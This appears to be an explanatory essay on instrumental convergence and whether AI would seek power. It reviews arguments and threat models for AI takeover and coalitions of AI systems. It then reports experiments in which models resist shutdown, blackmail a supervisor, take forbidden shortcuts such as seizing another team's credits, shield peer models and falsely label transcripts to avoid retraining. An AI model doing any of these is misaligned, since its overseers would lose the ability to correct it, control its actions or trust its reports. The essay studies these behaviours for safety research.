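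Coherence arguments still support a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes AI systems towards having goals, and Adam Bales accepts that the threat of exploitation may push them closer to expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they meet often. This pressure need not make them perfect maximisers. How close today's language models have come is an experimental question. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measures their preferences and counts them as coherent if they are complete and transitive.

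### Working backwards from a goal

Many defenders would accept a much weaker assumption than expected utility. Carlsmith's 2021 report doesn't mention a utility function when it describes the systems he worries about. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. A system can meet this description even if its preferences have gaps or contain a cycle. Carlsmith was still uneasy about the description, and named unclear concepts in this area as one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

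A commenter on *Against Instrumental Convergence* tries to make the argument work with even less rationality. The essay argues that most possible minds have no goals of the relevant kind. If we searched for a mind that could run a paperclip factory, we would probably find one that ran it just well enough to pass our test, and then perhaps sat idle or did something unrelated. The commenter replies that instrumental convergence applies to any mind that "backchains", or reasons backwards from an end to the means, even if it has no utility function. The coffee robot does this when it works back from the delivered cup to its off switch. The commenter expects most competent minds to reason like this somewhere, because it is so useful.

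The essay's author replies that understanding consequences implies nothing about behaviour. A paperclip machine may know that destroying the Earth would yield more paperclips, and have no particular concern for people, yet still not destroy it. A chess program tries to win but doesn't try to drug its opponent, because it searches only among chess moves. Another commenter agrees that the program wouldn't drug its opponent, but thinks convergence would appear within the game, as a habit of pursuing whatever helps in many chess plans. On this view, the danger would come from programs that plan in terms of the real world.

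The author imagines a random change that makes AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, try to get more computers. This wouldn't help it win its training games, so training would probably discard the change. That is a good argument about board games, but a system that developers train to complete jobs on real computers may well do better by getting more of them.

Backchaining therefore lies between knowing that power is useful and seeking it. A robot that reasons backwards looks for means in order to use them, so it does more than understand that they are useful. But it also needs some way of choosing between the plans it finds. If it carries out the first workable plan, it may set off for the café and never consider the switch. If its owner then reaches for the switch, she becomes an obstacle to the plan already under way, and backchaining is a way of removing obstacles. This somewhat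 supports the prediction that an AI would resist shutdown in the middle of a task. It gives much less support to the prediction that an AI would build up power in advance, because the AI would have to compare distant plans and find that the ones that involve gaining power are better.

Carlsmith's February 2025 essay groups the remaining conditions under agency, motivation and incentives. If the coffee robot failed to meet any one of them, it might leave its off switch alone.

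| What dangerous power-seeking requires | A robot that doesn't meet the condition |
|---|---|
| Agency: it can make plans and carry them out | It follows a fixed route and stops at a closed door |
| Agency: planning drives what it does in this case | It can explain how to disable the switch, but fetches coffee out of habit |
| Agency: it sticks to a plan long enough | It starts to unscrew the panel, then goes off to clean the kitchen |
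| Motivation: it cares about outcomes far enough ahead | It cares only about taking the next step correctly |
| Incentives: seeking power looks better than its other options | It expects its owner to notice and scrap it |

None of these conditions requires perfect consistency. An agent can meet them all while making mistakes and caring about many things, and Turner and Tadepalli's work on retargetability doesn't assume an ideal chooser either. But the same system has to meet all the conditions on the same occasion. If a language model can write a good plan for seizing power but nothing it does depends on the plan, it has met only part of the requirement for agency. The last row, incentives, is the cost-benefit condition again, so defenders who weaken the assumptions about rationality still have to estimate what an AI would gain and lose.

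### Can a rational agent drop its goal?

Goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that relies most directly on a claim about rationality. It seems that an agent that intends to achieve a goal should make sure it keeps that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. On their account, once an agent drops a goal, the requirement no longer applies to that goal.

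Southan and colleagues illustrate this with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will stop wanting to do it unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She spends that day painting and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and doesn't paint, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. In their view, she has been instrumentally rational throughout.

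Philosophers disagree about what rationality demands of someone who wants an end but won't take the necessary means. On the wide-scope view, she must resolve the conflict, but she can do so just as well by dropping the end as by taking the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* sets out a common objection, that some ways of resolving the conflict seem less rational than others. For example, she could decide that the means weren't necessary after all, which looks more like self-deception.

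Marian's critic replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she can see that there won't be one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of a means you will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it no longer has the goal. The critic answers that not taking the means is irrational whether or not the agent ever experiences a failure. The critic has the stronger argument if the agent wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting to be someone who succeeds at its goals.

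Other readers put the disagreement in terms of how an agent scores the future. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day and has two days. At the end of today, it can keep its goal or switch to wanting cakes, of which it could bake 50 tomorrow. If it maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ), where V₀ is its current goal and sₜ is the state of the world on day t, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it scores each day by the goal it will have then, it maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), and switching is worth 60. Such an agent would score even higher by switching to a goal that is very easy to achieve. One reader cited a theorem by Everitt, Filan and colleagues that leads to the same division, in which agents that judge the future by their present goal resist changes to it.

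Southan replies that the paper isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't predict that AI systems will change their goals. He grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The timing problem therefore does little damage to the danger argument, which requires only that many capable systems protect their goals, not that they would be irrational otherwise. Gallow's results for random desires also favour goal preservation. But the paper does expose an assumption that defenders of the argument seldom state, that an AI will judge future outcomes by its current goals. Training an AI on the results of long projects is likely to encourage this, but training it only on its next step isn't.

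A further exception came up in the discussion. Suppose an AI wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it has two steps left, getting the wire and bending it. If killing people wouldn't help it bend wire, it loses nothing by dropping the ban on killing while it gets the wire, since it will bend the wire the same way with or without the ban. An AI that maximises its present goal has a reason to protect only the parts of that goal that it expects to affect what it does. This weakens the hope that a well-meaning AI would guard its good values, because the rules that matter most may be ones it almost never expects to need.

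### Does capable AI have to be an agent?

All of this assumes that advanced AI will pursue objectives at all. Bales and colleagues note that the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that it is both possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals of this kind. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, many specialised systems would each do a particular task. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, but none of them would be a general agent.

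To fetch coffee, one system could plan a route, another could place the order and a third could steer the trolley. The route planner's task ends when it produces a route. It may plan routes far better than any person, but whether the trolley stays on doesn't affect its task. Together, the services may still contain a lot of knowledge about off switches, and an engineer could use one of them to design a better switch.

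Drexler's proposal is a good reply to the claim that a very capable system must have goals of its own, but it is weaker as a forecast. Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are very useful for complicated real-world tasks, which gives companies a reason to build them. He adds that training a system to do a complicated task well may produce one that pursues objectives, even if nobody intends it. Bales and colleagues cite Auto-GPT, an early program that gave ChatGPT internet access and let it work towards an aim, as an example of designers trying to add the missing structure for pursuing goals.

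Somebody also has to coordinate the services. If a person approves every step, the work can go no faster than she does, and a competitor who lets an AI coordinate them will usually finish sooner and more cheaply. The coordinating AI then has an objective, a model of the world and a choice of means, which is most of what Carlsmith's description requires. Even without a coordinator, a collection of services might come to behave like an agent, much as a company can pursue an aim that none of its departments has. People can still keep the objectives small and the deadlines short, as Drexler's approach would suggest, but they will lose some of the convenience that makes agents worth buying.

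## When would an imperfect AI seek enough power to cause a catastrophe?

An AI that pursues an objective may well seek some power, such as extra computing time or a means of delaying shutdown. But the claim that it would cause a catastrophe requires it to seek far more power, enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that nearly everyone wants to be paid, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

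The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne used instrumental convergence to argue that AI might destroy humanity. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies with the example of a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more of either is always worth what he would give up for it. Svarc thinks the argument needs a stronger premise: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best way to get what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity. The three philosophers answer that they never meant to prove that AI will do this. Their argument needs only that instrumental convergence takes a few percentage points off the chance that humanity survives by aligning AI. That is a fair reply if the aim is to estimate a risk, but it doesn't defend the premise Svarc asks for.

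The coffee robot shows why an agent might stop seeking power early. Disabling its off switch raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 90 to 99 per cent. Suppose locking the kitchen door would raise it to 99.5 per cent, and seizing the city's power grid would raise it to 99.9. Seizing the grid adds so little that the robot should not try it if the attempt has more than about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting it destroyed.

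An agent with a larger goal has more use for power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, compares two stock-trading systems. One has to advise on a single trade within the next minute, so control of a national economy would be little use to it. The other has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, so it can always use more power. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals of the second kind.

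### Being ready for surprises

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that people who predict power-seeking often conflate different meanings of "power". If two travellers take a bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi still catches the plane. Levinstein and Rushing call this goal-robust power, an agent's ability to achieve its particular goal even when things go wrong. They expect any AI with a distant goal to seek this kind of power.

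The danger comes from resource control, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including people's labour. An AI can be well prepared to pursue its goals without much of this control. Most people would take an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States because the job would get in the way of what they want to do. An AI that calculates digits of pi needs a reliable supply of computers. It might seize the chip factories, or it might prefer a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips.

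The pi example is persuasive only while the AI depends on people to run that economy. If it could run the factories itself, people would be another risk to its plans. Levinstein and Rushing accept that takeover might be among an AI's best plans if people threatened its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a material that people also need. The first exception could cover many cases, because people can switch off almost any system they control. Levinstein and Rushing estimate, as a personal judgement rather than a calculation, a 25 per cent chance that an advanced general AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They think extreme confidence either way would be unreasonable.

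### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney found that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can choose its favourite, so no other position can be worth more to it. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is worth nearly as much, because a small change in the probabilities an agent can achieve changes its expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that most expected utility maximisers would be tempted by near-absolute power, unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by seeking it.

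He thinks the prediction may be of little use in a world with many powerful parties. Even the strongest party in such a world can't hope for anything like absolute power. Pursuing power there is also risky and rules out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet life.

Whether an AI meets the cost-benefit condition depends heavily on which world it is in. Suppose the AI values its favourite outcome at 1 and a failed bid for power at 0, and expects 0.60 if it carries on peacefully. In a world with no serious rivals, a bid has a 96 per cent chance of success and making it uses up 0.01 of value, so bidding is worth 0.95, more than carrying on peacefully. In a world with many rivals, the chance of success is 12 per cent and the bid uses up 0.05, so bidding is worth only 0.07. The table adds three other agents facing the same two worlds.

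| Agent | Value of carrying on peacefully | Value of trying with no serious rivals | Value of trying among many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and ambitious | 0.60 | 0.95 (tries) | 0.07 (holds back) |
| Ambitious, but mistakes ruin a quarter of its successes | 0.60 | 0.71 (tries) | 0.04 (holds back) |
| Modest wants | 0.97 | 0.95 (holds back) | 0.07 (holds back) |
| Badly treated | 0.05 | 0.95 (tries) | 0.07 (tries) |

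In this example, mistakes in carrying out the bid don't change the decision in either world, but a mistake in judging the odds can. If the ambitious agent among many rivals thought it had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, it would value trying at 0.65 and go ahead, although it would fail 88 times in 100.

People are safe from the modest agent in both worlds, but only by a small margin in the first. If the chance of success in that world rose from 96 to 99 per cent, trying to gain power would be worth 0.98, and the modest agent would try too.

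Cappelen and colleagues suggest the case of the badly treated agent. They imagine people constantly destroying and replacing AI systems, taking the products of their labour and frustrating most of their goals. Such an agent would have so little to lose that rebelling would be worthwhile even with a poor chance of success. Treating AI systems better might therefore remove a reason to rebel, although it would do little to restrain an ambitious agent that was almost certain to win.

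The catastrophe claim is much more plausible if AI systems have no serious rivals. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish whether they will ever be in that position, because that depends on technology and politics.

### Does the AI's gain have to be our loss?

In Tarsney's pizza example, each friend has complete power over the order because the others would all give way. But if one friend insists on anchovies and another insists on a pizza without them, they can't both have the power to get what they want.

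A dispute over shutdown works the same way. If the coffee robot can keep running whatever its owner does, she can't stop it. Resources are less clear-cut. If an AI takes electricity from a hospital, the hospital loses it, but if the AI builds a new solar plant, it may gain resources without taking any from people.

Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the money she earns, and her patients gain it through better health. Instrumental convergence is most directly a claim about power-to, so inferring directly from it that people will lose power switches between the two meanings. The inference needs a further step. An AI might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering, or it might gain power-to in a way that harms them, for example by taking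 land they need.

Bales points out that an AI's motive for controlling people depends on how capable it is. A weak AI can't control them, while a very strong one may not need their work or fear their resistance. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that every AI capable of controlling people would fall within it. Competition for resources doesn't depend on this zone, because an AI could take what people need even if they were useless and harmless to it.

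He also distinguishes kinds of human disempowerment, which require different amounts of AI power:

- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs players with their consent and for their good doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, including their access to food, shelter and friendship.
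- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI could disempower people without causing a catastrophe. If AI systems left people most of the Earth's resources and used the rest of the galaxy for their own civilisation, humanity would have almost no say in the larger future, but people could still live well. An AI could also dominate one company's employees without affecting anyone else. Large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement would be closer to a catastrophe, and Bales thinks both are much more plausible if AI systems have goals that cover long periods and vast resources. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong given Bostrom and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

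### Why states don't destroy all their rivals

Svarc compares AI to countries, which seek power, plan decades ahead, favour their own citizens and come into conflict. He argues that these facts alone give us no strong reason to expect powerful states to destroy humanity. To be convinced, we would want to know how it might happen, including which weapons the states might use and what their leaders are like. He thinks we should ask for the same detail about AI.

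Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the comparison, and they accept that an agent seeking power may also care somewhat about others. But they argue that states deter each other because each can do the other serious damage, while people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering the next few thousand years, over which they think states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year adds up to about 26 per cent over 3,000 years.

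Their point about deterrence means the comparison is a reasonable guide only in a world with many rivals. Even there, the comparison is imperfect because human organisations, as Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values. A government's leaders usually want their families to survive a war, while an AI may have nothing comparable to protect.

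States also trade because conquest would often leave them worse off. Bales thinks an AI might trade with people for the same reason, since people could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled or form alliances with others. He cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many other countries can make it more likely, because each of the two then depends less on the other. So having many AI systems might make takeover harder but also give each system less reason to stay on good terms with people.

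Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, studies when such bargains would break down, focusing on AI with broadly human abilities. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute 100 units of resources. The AI would win a fight 40 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. The AI can expect 30 units from fighting and humanity 50, so both do better with any deal that gives the AI between 30 and 50 units and humanity the rest.

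If the AI wrongly puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent, it expects 55 units from fighting and rejects every deal that humanity would accept. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely because AI systems are hard to interpret and their abilities are hard to measure. He also expects both sides to have trouble making credible promises. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year, it will then be able to demand at least 70 units, whatever it agrees to today. People who foresee this may prefer to fight now. Conflict could therefore start even if neither side wanted to dominate the other.

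### One in a thousand

Even if hardly any AI systems would seek great power, companies may deploy so many that some do. Suppose there are 10,000 systems, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious bid for power. On average, ten will do so, and at least one almost certainly will. If people and the other systems have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each bid, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 9.5 per cent.

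These figures depend on the systems being independent. If all 10,000 are copies of one model, they may share the same flaw. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy makes a bid for power, and otherwise none does. The average number of bids is still ten, but if the bids happen, no copy is left to stop the others. Different companies' systems may also fail together if they are trained in similar ways. Having more developers can add variety, but it also makes it more likely that at least one of them is careless.

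Systems might also cooperate. Carlsmith's 2021 report suggests that copies may coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do, and that even systems with quite different goals might work together against humans. Cooperation could make a bid for power worthwhile for agents that would never try alone. Among many rivals, the ambitious agent in the table needs better than a 65 per cent chance of success, which it might reach only with allies. Sharing the gains would leave less for each ally if their goals differed, but not if they were copies that all wanted the same outcome in the world.

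Bales describes a way that even systems with small goals could come to seize control. If doing so were easy enough, they might sign a binding contract to do it together and use that control to serve all their goals. He notes that this would require very powerful systems that coordinate very well.

One bid for power can also affect the next. Carlsmith points out that a system may behave well for a long time because rebellion isn't yet worth the risk, then change course once other systems have thrown society into disorder. But early failures could also lead people to recall products, pass laws and watch AI systems more closely, which would make later bids harder.

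Well-behaved systems might keep the others in check. Cappelen and colleagues consider a simple model in which the systems bargain instead of fighting. Suppose each AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. With a single superintelligence, people have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. With many, about half are aligned and secure about half the resources, which is much better for people than an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

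Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt this result. The systems may fight, a minority may find it easy to destroy humanity even if the rest object, and making a system safe may leave it less capable than its rivals. The model also assumes that alignment varies from system to system. If one training method produces them all, they may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and people's odds are again fifty-fifty.

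People could also lose control without any AI system seeking it. As Bales notes, many systems that each take a modest amount of resources could together leave people with too little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which AI replaces human work and judgement in the economy, culture and government. As institutions depend less on people, voting and consumer choice give people less control over them. Such a process could be catastrophic even if the catastrophe claim were false, and testing each system for signs of power-seeking might not reveal it.

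## What do experiments on today's AI systems show?

The odds in those examples are invented, but since 2025 researchers have measured how often real AI systems resist shutdown or break rules to finish a task. Most of these experiments use language models as agents, which read files, run commands and send messages until the task is done. These agents make mistakes, and developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. They shouldn't show convergent behaviour if it requires perfect pursuit of a single goal.

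### Maths problems and an off switch

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments. A model works through a list of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will trigger a shutdown. It can allow the shutdown, or interfere and keep working. Palisade reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model often interfered, and sometimes did so even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

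Palisade's larger study covered thirteen models and counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions after the shutdown warning. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

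In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined whether the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority. The team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step triggered the shutdown, so a model that looked around before complying counted as a failure.

Gemini complied with shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no advance notice. When the team told it that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. When the team also explained how to comply and said that this took precedence over everything else, it reached 100 per cent. It stayed there when the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. The same instructions worked in all 500 runs on o3 and all 500 on o4-mini. A model that complies in 1,000 out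 of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, and the team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. The team also tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found it less effective, so the difference in wording probably explains some of the difference between the two groups' results.

A newer model shows the same sensitivity. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when it had only a warning, and in about 2 per cent when instructed to allow the shutdown. The test used maths problems, much like the Palisade test described in Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*. Fangcun cautioned that the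 model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

Thorstad doubts that results like Palisade's support fears of catastrophe, because the models did no harm by staying on, the study used a single task, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He is right that this is very different from an AI that resists shutdown while doing something terrible. But the high rates of resistance without a clear instruction still matter, because people who give an agent a task seldom think to tell it whether a shutdown takes priority over the task. Developers could add that instruction by default, and this evidence suggests it would nearly always work.

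### Three explanations

The models may reason, as the coffee robot does, that they can't finish the maths if they are switched off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) takes this view, and attributes such behaviour to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct.

Russell's coffee robot had no built-in wish to survive, but he now emphasises that AI systems may pick up such a wish by imitating people. In a November 2026 talk, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he argued that developers have in effect been producing "imitation humans" since about 2020. The people who wrote the training text wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so he expects systems that learn from it to have the same objectives. If he is right, an AI could want to survive for its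 own sake, which would make survival a final goal rather than an instrumental one.

The behaviour could also be an artefact of the test. A model may give priority to the wrong instruction, or treat the shutdown warning as a possible part of the puzzle. Gemini's output raised the second possibility in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs without advance notice, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures after the team had told it to comply.

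Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Means-end reasoning | Imitation of human text | Artefact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has already finished its task | No resistance | Some resistance | No resistance |
| A clear order to accept shutdown comes with a threat to wipe the model | No change, if the model gives the order enough weight | More resistance | No resistance |
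| A shortcut no longer helps with the task | The model stops using it | Little change | Little change |
| The AI in the scenario has a different name | No change | Behaviour changes | No change |

Google DeepMind's results bear on the first two rows. When the team moved the shutdown order to the end, after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time. They didn't resist when threatened with replacement either. A strong imitated instinct for self-preservation should have led to resistance in at least one of these cases, unless training to follow instructions suppressed it. But the results don't distinguish means-end reasoning from confusion, since both depend on an unfinished task.

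In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a reader and a member of the DeepMind team disagreed about how to interpret the experiment. The reader thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis, because a model that sees that shutdown would stop its work, and acts on this until a firm instruction outweighs it, is following the logic of instrumental convergence. The team member replied that this was only narrow convergence, tied to one task and the facts of one situation, and that the experiment was no evidence that training had given a model a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader answered that convergence had never meant more than the narrow kind, repeated over many tasks.

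The reader is right about the thesis, since the coffee robot's reasoning is narrow too. But the team member's distinction matters for safety, because a general drive to resist would persist after the task ended and despite an instruction to stop resisting. A narrow reason disappears when the task ends, and people can outweigh it with an instruction, which raises C in the cost-benefit condition.

### Blocking the honest route

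Testing the third row requires changing how useful misconduct is while keeping everything else the same. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this with seven office-like computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so a model has to find it in the files. Ten models did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in all.

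Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows seven of the eight conditions, and the eighth tested whether being watched made a difference.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
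| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

This is close to what the cost-benefit condition predicts. While the honest route is open, a model gains very little from the shortcut. Once that route is blocked, the gain, G, is the whole value of finishing the job. If the shortcut is useless, G is zero, and models leave it alone even though they are allowed to use it. Confusion is a poor explanation for the shortcuts models took. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts towards the task. In 69 of those 83, the model had opened the relevant rules before it acted, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. Models showed clear signs of suspecting a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in one of those.

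Imitation is harder to rule out as an explanation. People also cut corners when the proper procedure doesn't work, so a model that copied office workers might produce similar results.

Raising the stakes made no difference to how often the models broke rules. An agent that reasons from means to ends should be readier to break a rule for a job it cares more about, but only if breaking the rule makes success more likely. In these runs the honest route was open, and models with an open route completed 98.9 per cent of their jobs, nearly always by the official procedure, so a shortcut could add almost nothing to their chance of success. A sharper test would raise the stakes and block the honest route at the same time, which none of the eight conditions did.

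Most runs with a blocked route still ended without a violation. In one budget job, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the work unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, leaving the finance department to sort it out later. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, whereas two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts. In a follow-up with the honest route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A small change, either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report that they were stuck, cut this to 4 of 18.

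A model can break a rule it would otherwise keep when that is the only way to finish a task, as we would expect if it gives the rule finite weight. That weight evidently varies a lot between models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any of the models was planning strategically against its users, and the violations were small and occurred in short tasks.

### Blackmail and science fiction

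In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most widely reported experiment, called "agentic misalignment". A model with access to a fictional company's emails could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models from other developers also took harmful actions in similar scenarios. According to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*, the blackmail rate reached 96 per cent in Claude Opus 4.

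In *Teaching Claude Why*, the full account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They considered whether Claude's later training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar kind of situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

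Their best evidence for this is that the AI's name affected its behavior (the last row of the table of predictions). In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. The sabotage was just as useful to the AI under either name, so means-end reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference would make sense if safety training had shaped the character "Claude" more than the others the model could play.

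Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, they cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. This is consistent with models imitating the characters they read about. But the stories may also have taught the models to care about decency, which would make even an agent that reasons from ends to means blackmail less.

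Imitation and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations in this case. When models chose blackmail, their written reasoning was often that a shutdown would stop them from serving their goal, which is almost word for word the coffee robot's argument. Human writing is full of characters who reason like that. A model can learn from text to play an agent that works out what its goals require, and its behavior will then look like both imitation and instrumental convergence.

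Some kinds of training reduced this misbehaviour much more than others. Across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a set one twenty-eighth of that size, made up of chats in which the AI faces no temptation itself but gives thoughtful advice to a person describing an ethical dilemma.

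The difference between these methods matters more than the final figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so a low score can mean that a model has learned the test. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 to May 2026 had a blackmail rate of zero, but Kutasov and colleagues say they still can't rule out scenarios in which a model would take catastrophic action. Russell overstated the evidence when he cited the blackmail experiments as proof that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation. An instinct that strong should be harder to remove, and it should have appeared when Google DeepMind threatened to wipe its models.

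Imitation of human writing is a better explanation than instrumental convergence when models protect each other. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects findings that models shielded other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A Bulgarian press report, *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, describes a test in which agents ordered to switch off another system tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. Saving the other system doesn't advance the task of switching it off, but the agents may have been imitating the loyalty that is common in human writing.

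Some evidence suggests that models also favour themselves in their judgements. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models in the role of the system already in use tended to prefer themselves to a replacement that performed slightly better. When put in the role of the replacement, most preferred themselves if the replacement had any advantage at all. Caution about replacing a working system could explain the first preference, but not why the judgement depended on the model's role. In some models, a large enough gap in performance overcame the bias.

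### A false label to protect a value

Self-preservation is only one of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior closer to another, goal preservation. The researchers gave models transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance. The models only had to label whether the AI had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

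In one version, the prompt added that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label, "compliant", in 74.4 per cent of calls. In another version, the prompt said that developers would use the "compliant" transcripts instead, so a falsely labelled transcript would now be used in that training. The rate of false labels fell to 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 85.6 to 16.7 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

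This experiment isolates means-end reasoning best of all of these, because only the stated consequence of the label changed while the transcripts and the right answer stayed the same. A loose definition of "compliant" explains part of the behaviour, since a stricter one raised Opus 4.8's rate of correct labels to 92.2 per cent. But when Lynch and colleagues kept the loose definition and let models decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still chose the false label in 16.7 per cent of calls.

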